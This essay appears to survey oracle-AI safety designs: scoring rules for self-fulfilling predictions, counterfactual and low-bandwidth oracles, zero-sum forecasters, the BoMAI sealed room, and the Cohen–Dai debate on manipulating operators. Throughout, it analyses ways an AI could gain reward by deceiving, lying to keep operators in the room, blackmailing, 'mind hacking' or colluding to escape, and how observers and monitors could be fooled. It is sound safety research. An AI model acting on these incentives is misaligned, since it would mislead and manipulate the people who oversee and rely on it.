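Var(*F*) measures how widely *F* spreads around its average. If the answer does not affect *F*, the AI cannot change this part. The other part is zero at *o* = E(*F*) and negative everywhere else, so the AI does best by honestly reporting the average. For example, if downtime is equally likely to be 4 or 8 hours, answering 6 gives an average reward of −4, while answering 8 gives −8.

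If the answer does affect *F*, both parts depend on *o*, and the AI can also earn more by making *F* easier to predict. For example, if the AI may print advice along with its number, it could forecast 720 hours and print advice that leads the engineer to switch the system off for a 30-day month. The forecast would be perfectly accurate and earn 0, the highest possible score.

Current forecasting systems mostly avoid influencing the outcomes they predict during training, because they learn from past events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events that had already happened, such as whether the US government would suspend certain tariffs. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and the system that recorded the outcomes never saw the forecasts,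 so no forecast could change the outcome it described. The researchers trained five versions, each with a different strictly proper rule, and the average squared error on new questions fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. All five rules favour the same honest answer in theory, but the versions differed in how well their stated probabilities matched the real frequencies, so a proper rule does not guarantee that training will find that answer.

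### Predictions that change their own outcome

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a firm would earn a profit of *x* if nobody published a prediction. Publishing a prediction of *o* changes the profit to 0.7*x* + 0.6*o*, because investors and customers respond to the number. If *x* is 6 and the AI predicts 6, the firm earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is off by 1.8. The self-confirming prediction satisfies *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5.

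An AI whose reward is −(*F* − *o*)² therefore does best by predicting 10.5. The prediction is accurate, since the firm does earn 10.5, but making it raises the firm's profit by 75% compared with saying nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that another rule, 2*Fo* − *o*², differs from this one only by the term *F*², which an AI without influence on *F* cannot change, so both rules reward the same answer. But here the AI does influence *F*. The second rule gives a reward of 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which increases with *o*, so it favours the largest profit the AI is allowed to predict, however inaccurate.

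When a question has several self-fulfilling answers, the AI's choice among them can decide what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces *p*, the real probability becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so it equals the announced probability at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies the squared-error rule to this formula.

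| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The rule penalises honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run equally, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. The AI gets the lowest penalty for announcing that a run is certain, which is false and the most damaging thing it could print.

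Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. Leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes. The reason is that small misreports incur very small penalties. Under squared error, the penalty for misreporting by 1 percentage point is a hundredth of the penalty for misreporting by 10, but the effect on the outcome is still roughly a tenth as large. For a small enough misreport, the gain from a more predictable outcome exceeds the penalty.

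They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. For questions with two outcomes, they found rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. These rules make accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on them might forecast badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

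Another option is to change the training procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that treat the outcome of the last forecast as fixed while choosing the next one. For the firm, predicting 6 produces 7.8, so the next prediction is 7.8. That produces 8.88, and the sequence approaches 10.5. The procedure never compares forecasts by what they would cause, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling answer to another. The answer it reaches depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, but one of 70% drifts up to 90%, so a run may happen even though the AI has no incentive to cause it.

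Whether a real AI would learn to exploit its influence depends on how developers build and select it. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independent answers to keep behaving as if its own answers had no effect. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less confident, because an AI that searches for the answer with the highest expected score could find self-fulfilling answers without being trained on them. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters whose predictions shape events, and a model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unexpected way once it can influence outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that good strategies for maximising long-term accuracy might involve making the world more predictable.

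### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. At the hospital it would work as follows.

1. The engineer asks about next month's downtime, and the oracle chooses a number *o*.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, for example 1 in 100.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the engineer read the answer.
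4. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. A program stores it, waits for the month to end, measures the downtime *F*, and pays the oracle *S*(*F*, *o*).

The reward is *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*), where *E* is the erasure and *I*_E is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*], the average score when erasure happens. The oracle's answer cannot change the probability of erasure. When erasure happens, the answer cannot change *F* either, because nobody has read it. This restores the condition that a proper rule needs, so the best answer is E(*F* | *E*), the average downtime when the answer stays hidden.

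The oracle gains no reward by manipulating the engineer, even if doing so leads to its release, because the reward is already fixed at 0 before the engineer starts reading. The oracle still has a reason to be accurate, since it must choose its answer without knowing whether the draw will erase that answer. If it could tell that a person would read the answer, it would get 0 for any answer, and the reward would no longer favour a useful one.

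To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 imaginary firms. Without a published prediction, the firms earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed the firm's profit by the formula above. The network learned only from erased answers. Its squared error went to zero on those answers but not on published ones, because publishing changed the profits. For the largest firm, the trained network predicts 25, which is right if nobody reads it, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 32.5.

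The experiment confirms that the training procedure finds the hidden-answer prediction. It could not show that the design restrains a skilled manipulator, because this network received only the firm's number and could not model its readers. The case for safety depends on the mathematics, and it holds in practice only if erased answers stay hidden and the oracle cannot manipulate the program that checks them.

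### What the counterfactual oracle cannot answer

The program has to be able to check the answer without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and the program receives the result. The program can measure downtime from the hospital's logs, but it can't use them to judge whether a redesign of the appointment system was wise. Learning is also slow. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, the oracle learns from only about one question in a hundred, and the engineer then has to wait a month for the result.

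The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, which may differ from what happens once someone does. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection to counterfactual questions in general. Anyone who reads the answer already knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. An investor who reads that a firm will earn 6 would be wrong to expect 6, because publishing that figure leads to earnings of 7.8.

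The counterfactual oracle suits questions about what will happen without intervention, but not questions about the effect of publishing its answer. Suppose the appointment system will be down for 20 hours if nobody intervenes, and a cheap repair would reduce this to 2. The oracle answers 20, the engineer makes the repair, and the forecast turns out to be wrong by 18 hours, but it was useful because it prompted the repair. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

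Consulting a second oracle after an erasure can make the first oracle's answer falsely reassuring, even if nobody has manipulated anyone. If the engineer finds the first answer erased and asks another oracle, that oracle may warn of 20 hours of downtime, leading to a repair that cuts it to 2. The first oracle's best answer is then 2, because that is the downtime when its own answer is erased. But in the other 99 cases out of 100, the engineer reads the first oracle's "2", sees no need for a repair, and the system is down for 20 hours. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the same question again after an erasure. The hospital would have to follow this rule even when the question was urgent.

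Holtman's version never erases a real answer. The AI uses two models, one of the real world and a planning model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning model, then shows that answer to the real engineer. The AI still has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on people, because the people in the planning model never see it.

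The difficulty is now in learning, because the AI has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman notes that the random erasures in the original design solve this problem by supplying real examples. Periods when people received answers to unrelated questions might also supply examples, since those answers told people as little about the current question as a blank screen would. If the AI learns incorrectly how people respond to a blank screen, its answers will be wrong, and there will be no erased cases to check them against. The warning about second oracles also applies here, because the imagined people might respond to a blank screen by asking someone else.

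### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its operators consider safe. The operators could draw up the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That length presumably depends on the reader, so estimating it would require experiments on readers.

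If the list contains company names and the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the reward could be 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced values for those in between. The operators act on the answer, observe the week's prices, give the reward and end the episode. The reward has to cover one question at a time, because an oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together formed a dangerous message.

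The same problem arises when operators split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two 5-bit oracles. The split is safe if the operators can check the first oracle's half of the answer, then reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to their release. They can do this without communicating if each can predict the other's output.

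A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Naming a company may be enough to make investors buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, and they consider questions worst when naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. For the hospital, "Which of these five servers will fail first?" is a reasonable question if the engineer only orders a spare part, but a poor one if the engineer moves all the traffic onto the other four.

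They also suggest that the reward can depend on human judgement. A funder choosing a research project could pay for both the oracle's suggestion and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion seemed. This extends the design to questions that no program can check. It also brings back the incentives of a human rating, although the oracle can now influence the judge only through its choice from the list and the project itself.

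### Predictions about each possible action

A forecast influences events mostly through what people do after reading it. The engineer could therefore ask what would happen after each possible action, instead of what will happen. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how this can produce a correct answer when the original question has none. Suppose the government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast gives a Covid wave a probability above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. Every forecast is then wrong, because a wave comes only if the forecast gives it a probability of one half or less. But the forecast "there will be a wave without distancing and no wave with it" is correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts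 are well defined as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

The AI can then gain by influencing which action the reader takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the economics of forecasting that also fits the hospital. Repair A has a 50% chance of fixing the system and repair B has a 25% chance. The engineer will choose whichever repair the AI says is more likely to work. If the AI reports honestly, the engineer chooses A, and the AI's expected score under squared error is −0.25, because a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict when its chance is 50%. If the AI reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the engineer chooses B and the AI's expected score is about −0.19. Nobody tries repair A, so nothing exposes the lie, and the AI's record on the repairs that people try looks good.

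They prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and they offer two remedies. One rewards the AI according to how well things turn out for the reader. The AI then has no reason to steer the engineer towards the worse repair, but the designer has to write down what counts as a good outcome, which a reward for accuracy was supposed to avoid. Hudson adds that this remedy can fail if the outcome changes the reader's wishes or their ability to report honestly.

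The other remedy removes the reward for choosing easy questions. The expected squared error on a repair with success probability *p* and forecast *f* is (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the AI's error and the second is unavoidable uncertainty. Penalizing the AI only for the first term means that it neither gains nor loses by lying about repair A, since its forecast for the repair that the engineer carries out is accurate either way. The hospital would also need at least two results from each repair it tried to estimate *p*(1 − *p*), so the method suits routine decisions better than a single irreversible one.

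Hudson's solution uses two AIs to penalise lying. Each forecasts both repairs and is rewarded with its own score minus the other's, so their rewards always add up to zero. The engineer goes by the more favourable forecast for each repair. If one AI reports 20% for repair A while the other honestly reports 50%, the engineer chooses A. The first AI then has an expected squared error of 0.34 and the second has 0.25, so the first loses 0.09 and the second gains the same amount. If both AIs report 20%, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the honest forecast. An AI gains nothing by steering the engineer towards a repair whose outcome is easier to predict, because it is easier for the other AI to predict as well.

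Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can give the incentive for honesty. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the simulated user chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and worked fastest when the two forecasts differed.

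These simulated models were trained directly on their effect on the user's choice, which makes them a demanding test of the incentive but a poor guide to how often it arises by accident. The main theorems assume that both AIs know the true probabilities and can gain nothing but their scores. Two zero-sum forecasters cannot both benefit from colluding over scores, but they could if release from confinement were rewarded separately, as it is in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model.

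### Removing the AI's choice between predictions

More recent work accepts that predictions influence people and tries to prevent the AI from using that influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens after someone reads its answers. Developers also must not choose between versions by their accuracy after release, because that would favour versions that make self-fulfilling predictions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, a separate program uses written rules that people can inspect to choose between them.

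Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. With invented figures of one in a billion for *R* and a thousand for *C*, the limit would be one in a million. They argue that both quantities should be small but do not measure them. Their argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover an honest mistake that leads the engineer to turn off the only backup.

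Heitzig considers how an oracle should answer when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true, so an oracle that picks one decides the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that it report a range instead, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. The rule selects the smallest set of values that contains exactly the results people could bring about by acting on the set or any part of it. Under certain conditions, this set is the range from what would happen without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the firm in the earlier example, the answer would be "between 6 and 10.5", which includes both the counterfactual oracle's prediction and the self-fulfilling one.

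The founder gets a less satisfying answer. In Heitzig's worked version, her startup has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, which is below the 80% at which optimism starts to sustain itself. The smallest set therefore includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A more even-handed version of the rule includes all three, but its answer, "between 10% and 90%", hardly helps her decide. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to every answer it might have given, but it can only observe how they reacted to the one it gave. Heitzig leaves open how an AI could learn the other reactions.

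## Theory of rewards that stop before the operator can act outside

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which earns no reward from the answers that people read, another design lets a person read and score every answer but stops counting reward before that person can act on any of them outside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) calls this design BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) develops it further. The AI is boxed because it shares a sealed room with its operator, and myopic because it counts only the reward of the current episode. The design is meant to remove the AI's incentive to gain power over the outside world to control its own reward.

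### The sealed room

The operator starts an episode from inside the room, and the door locks. In each round, the AI displays a text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward from 0 to 1. Both the text and the reply have limited length. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the AI receives 0 for every remaining round.

The room's seal has to stop information as well as people. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass room surrounded by a near-vacuum, two concrete shells and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot reach the computer. If the air pressure between the layers rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They estimate that a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

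The AI chooses its text to maximise

*V* = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ]

where *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the rewards for the *m* rounds of the current episode. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum. The argument that this makes the AI indifferent to the outside world has four steps.

1. The AI chooses its text only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
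3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world in any particular way therefore does not help the AI earn reward.

Suppose the hospital engineer takes the question about the slow appointment system into such a room. The AI could print a text that persuades the engineer to leave and connect it to the hospital network. But the connection would come too late to add anything to *V*, and the AI could lose the rewards of the unused rounds because the engineer left early.

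Ending the rewards when the operator leaves can encourage the AI to lie to keep them in the room. Wei Dai pointed this out in the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen's forum post about the design. If someone describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, a truthful "yes" makes them leave and ends the rewards, so the AI does better by answering "no". Similarly, if a truthful warning about a failing backup made the engineer leave after two rounds out of ten, the AI would lose up to 8 points. Dai later suggested that the operator could enter a single total reward at any time, and Cohen agreed that one reward could end the episode. The AI would then gain nothing by keeping the operator in the room.

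### What the theorem proves

The four steps show that acting on the outside world is useless to the AI, but not that the AI will believe this. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It does this by comparing world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. It plans with the world-model it considers most probable.

Cohen and colleagues describe two world-models that the AI might be unable to tell apart. In one, the reward is the number that the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the record perfectly. But an AI that plans with the memory model could have a reason to trick the operator into an unsafe act, such as starting a process outside that later alters the stored number. The real reward gives it no such reason.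 The researchers conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram does not guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the diagram describes the real situation, while the AI acts on what it has learned.

Their solution is to make the AI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with ℓ memory cells to use during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If β is one half, needing 20 extra cells cuts a program's starting weight by a factor of about a million. Because no information leaves the room during an episode, a program can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then use unlimited memory to work out what happened there. But a program in which outside events determine the current reward has to work out those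 events during the episode, when memory is scarce.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in the same episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that there is an episode after which the AI plans only with benign world-models.

The proof combines three statements. First, the most probable world-model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about what actually happens. Second, if β is small enough, this model will probably stop using more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Third, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the perfectly accurate one. Therefore, if β is small enough, the most probable model will probably be benign eventually.

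The last statement is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They also assume that the true world is among the programs the AI considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. They looked for evidence about memory in a public leaderboard of AIs that play simple simulated games and control simulated robots. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of quantities describing it. The network for a pendulum described by 3 numbers had a width of 8, while the one for a two-legged walker described by 24 numbers had a width of 400. On a harder course for the same walker, the width was 1,600.

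The general trend supports the assumption, but the walker shows that difficulty matters as well as size. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They found no existing data for a closer test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Unlike the games, the room also contains a person. In a discussion of an earlier version of BoMAI, one participant suggested that simulating what the operator does after leaving might help a program understand the operator's mind, and so predict the rewards inside the room. Cohen replied that the argument needed only some shorter computation to do the same job. Cohen and colleagues have since replaced the assumption at issue, but a similar doubt applies to the new one, because a person's replies depend on a great deal of knowledge about the outside world.

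The theorem also doesn't identify the episode after which the AI is safe. Paul Christiano observed in the discussion of Cohen's post that safety in the limit is easier to get if you assume nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal reply about the early period. They expect the AI to learn quickly that reward stops once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

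According to a companion theorem, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its text in some episodes. The mentor takes over less and less often as the AI has less to learn. In the discussion, Cohen explained that the AI does not explore by itself because an AI that tested every possibility would have to try disastrous actions to find out whether they earned reward.

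Nobody can run this algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, an idealised method for playing games that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero, and hope that designers can use the sealed room and the short horizon in practical systems. The theorem would not apply to a language model in the same room, because the model's training does not weigh world-models by the memory they use. The four-step argument would still describe the model's real incentives, but we would not know whether it had learned them correctly.

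### Why the operator is still a target

BoMAI prevents the AI's text from affecting its reward through the outside world, but the text can still affect the reward through the operator's state of mind, because the operator reads the text before typing the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it.

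Myopia removes the benefit of influencing the operator for the sake of later episodes. However, the grooming in the example would still increase total reward within an episode of three or more scored rounds. As with MONA, manipulation that raises the score immediately could be rewarded even in an episode with only one scored round.

Dai asked what questions would be worth putting to such an AI. Cohen conceded that its task could be to give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not to give the true answer to a difficult question, because the operator must be able to turn success at the task into a reward without leaving the room. Christiano made a similar objection and added that anyone relying on such a system would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

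Cohen still thought plausible answers could be useful. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and return knowing more about why it failed. After enough rounds, a correct proposal might be the easiest way to convince a well-informed judge. The researcher could also ask in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. Dai objected that this argument would also be selected for sounding good, so the researcher would need another episode to attack it, and another to attack the reply. Cohen accepted that the number of possible arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially.

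Cohen and colleagues regard deception of the operator as a failure that people can safely learn from, because the AI has no goals outside the room. This is reasonable when the harm is a few months wasted on a research proposal, but less so for the engineer, who may not find out that a convincing answer was wrong until after deleting the hospital's only backup. The patients' records would then be lost, even though the AI gains nothing from the deletion.

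They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once the door opens. This works if the operator is willing to throw away everything the AI has printed. An engineer who still wants to use the advice would have to know which parts were harmful.

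### The disagreement about "mind hacking"

Cohen's original forum post described the AI as "benign". Dai objected that, in the limit, it would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that the design doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to the operator. He had meant only that the AI has no goals outside the room, and the published papers use "unambitious" instead. They disagreed about how dangerous an operator might be after leaving, not about whether the AI has an incentive to win over the operator.

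Cohen first discussed the possibility that the operator would leave hypnotised, and asked Dai how likely it was that hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn reward. Dai was more worried about ordinary persuasion. The AI might talk the operator into a worldview that implied being generous to the AI, or give a series of answers that felt extremely insightful and invited more questions. The operator might then want to share these ideas with other people. Dai put the probability that hypnosis or this kind of persuasion would be the best strategy above 0.9, if episodes had enough exchanges and answers could be long enough. This is a personal judgement about what would earn a very capable AI the most reward, not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

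Cohen found it plausible that the reward would favour making the operator "devoted" to the AI. But most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and the AI would have no reason to teach the operator how. Cohen's general rule was that surprising outcomes, by default, happen only when something optimises for them. A high-scoring text, like one chosen at random, is very unlikely to cause human extinction by accident.

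Dai answered that the danger was the spread of bad but extremely persuasive ideas, rather than an operator seizing power. Dai thought such ideas could keep humanity from ever working out certain moral and philosophical questions correctly. Cohen thought history might help in judging how surprising this would be, and doubted that even Christianity had been contagious enough, or harmful enough, to count as an example. They agreed that a superintelligent AI could probably cause this if it tried. They still disagreed about whether it could happen as a side effect of an AI trying to make one person in a closed room love it.

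Cohen's rule fits this case imperfectly, though it is a sensible starting point. The reward does optimise for something close to what Dai feared, which is ideas that a particular person finds compelling. If the features that make an idea compelling to the operator also make people want to pass it on, the reward will favour ideas that spread, even though nothing selects for spreading directly. Cohen's own case for the design depends on a similar connection. The AI gets no reward for scientific progress outside the room, but Cohen expected progress to follow because it tends to accompany the operator's satisfaction.

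Dai's scenario, however, requires much more than a persuaded operator. The ideas would also have to withstand scrutiny by colleagues and critics whom the AI never modelled as its audience, and who could take as long as they liked to reply. Neither participant offered evidence about how often such ideas arise. In the engineer's case, one mistaken belief about the backup is enough to cause harm the same afternoon.

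### Patching one form of manipulation at a time

Cohen's practical answer was to experiment. If an operator came out of the room hypnotised, the designers could change the set-up and try again. Dai thought that repeated attempts would make both useful answers and catastrophic manipulation more likely. Suppose that many forms of manipulation could earn the AI a high reward, and that a few of them are catastrophic. Designers who abandon the approach after the first manipulated operator have met only one form, but if they block that form and restart the AI, they will meet another, which could be catastrophic.

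If a share *s* of the forms is catastrophic and each attempt encounters a new form at random, the chance of encountering at least one catastrophic form in *k* attempts is about 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The table shows this chance for three invented values of *s*.

| Attempts | 5% catastrophic | 1% catastrophic | 0.1% catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
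| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |

If the share is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe is 40% over ten attempts and more than 50% over fourteen, but with a share of 0.1% it is only 1% over ten attempts. Cohen was not persuaded by Dai's argument, saying in effect that the share is small because nothing optimises for catastrophe.

Real attempts would not be random draws. A good patch might block a whole family of tricks, so the designer would need fewer attempts. But the designer can patch only the tricks that somebody notices. After several rounds, the remaining tricks would tend to be the ones that operators and observers find hardest to recognise, and the designer might mistake one of them for success. The table also leaves out any harm short of catastrophe, although each attempt uses a real person as the test subject.

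### Limits, observers and automatic scores

Dai's estimate depended on long answers and many exchanges, and Dai suggested limiting both, which would give the AI less room to build up a worldview. But Dai also noted that the design can handle only questions whose answers the operator can evaluate within one episode, and that longer episodes with several people in the room would widen that range. The limits therefore also make it harder for the operator to check the AI's answers. An engineer with one page and ten minutes may have to accept a false claim about the backup that an hour of questions would have exposed.

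Cohen proposed dividing the room in two and having a second person observe the operator for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate across the divide. In one version, the observer can only end the episode, so the AI loses the rewards from the remaining rounds. In another, the observer can set the reward for the whole episode to 0, which is a much stronger deterrent.

With the figures used earlier, an honest answer scores 0.70 and a manipulative one scores 0.90, or 0 if noticed. If the engineer notices 10% of manipulative answers, their average score is 0.81. An observer who catches 15% of the rest lowers this to 0.6885, so honest answers score slightly higher. But if the observer also mistakenly cancelled the reward for 2% of honest answers, their average would fall to 0.686, and manipulation would again have a slight advantage.

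An observer might recognise a trance, but the kind of persuasion Dai described is harder to recognise, because an operator who has just adopted a false worldview may look exactly like one who has learned something. Letting the observer read the AI's text would help, but the AI could then manipulate the observer too.

Another participant in the discussion argued that protecting the operator could make the AI more dangerous. On this view, an AI that can easily get full reward by manipulating the operator will never bother with anything harder, such as breaking out of the room. It will also never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen accepted this limit on usefulness, but expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, which is nearly the opposite of Dai's estimate. Cohen argued that the safety comes from the sealed room rather than the operator's weakness,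 and that easy reward would not be enough to contain the AI if the room leaked.

A rival AI could also act as the observer. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding an AI debate inside the room, with both AIs losing if the door opens before the end. In the earlier discussion, Dai pointed out that a losing AI could claim that its opponent was hacking the judge's mind and that the judge should stop reading. The judge could not ask the opponent for a reply without risking being hacked.

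Cohen suggested that the judge should stop reading but give the accuser only a 25% chance of winning, to discourage false alarms. Dai replied that the manipulating AI would then win 75% of the time even when caught, better than the 50% it could expect from an honest debate between equals. Cohen then proposed instead that the accuser must expose the manipulation in words. That works if seeing through a manipulative argument is easier than making one, but neither knew how to verify this without putting a person in the room. Dai compared the difficulty to a bug in a computer's networking software, which can let a single message take control of the machine before any other program can stop it.

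With automatic scoring, the AI gains nothing by persuading anyone. Cohen and colleagues write that a program could replace the operator for simple tasks, and that the human is there to extend the range of tasks, not to make the system safer. In the discussion, Cohen described a machine that makes a protein using the AI's text as the recipe, measures one of the protein's properties and sets the reward accordingly. But the AI's text then produces a physical substance without a person deciding whether to make it, and Cohen noted that safety in this example depends more on the seal of the room.

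The hospital's test copy would be a safer scorer. It could run inside the room, and the engineer would read the winning settings only after the reward was final. The test would also have to check the backup, or the fastest settings might be the ones that turn the backup off. No such test exists for a persuasive argument or a research plan, the tasks that Cohen and colleagues say need a human judge.

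Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards the AI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and types the probability *c* that it will happen. The AI's reward is log *c* if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it does not, and the AI tries to maximise the expected value of this reward. If the event happens, the reward is −0.11 (using natural logarithms) when the operator typed 90% and −0.69 when the operator typed 50%. The AI predicts the event using a model in which its own text has no effect on the outcome, so making events predictable would not increase the reward it expects.

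Under this reward, an operator's false belief usually lowers the AI's reward, so a comforting lie about the backup would no longer help the AI if the final question concerned the backup. Cohen had considered a similar scheme before designing BoMAI and described some of its weaknesses in the forum discussion. With a badly chosen scoring rule, the AI might advise the operator to predict that every proposed treatment will fail, since most do. If the final question were unrelated to the operator's own, the AI might respond to a request for cancer treatments by teaching economics. The AI can also earn the same reward whether the operator understands the system or has only learned to type whatever number the AI recommends.

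## Experiments that train models on human feedback

Only experiments can show whether training leads a model to manipulate people, because diagrams and proofs show only which rewards favour manipulation. Two studies from late 2024 tested this with language models. One rewarded a model for pleasing simulated users, and the other trained models to win human approval, then measured how often real people misjudged their answers.

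### A model trained on thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company might do this because the ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps.

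1. The model held thousands of conversations with simulated users.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers updated the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

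Training stopped when the ratings levelled off. The conversations took place in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations. Another AI judged how harmful the replies were.

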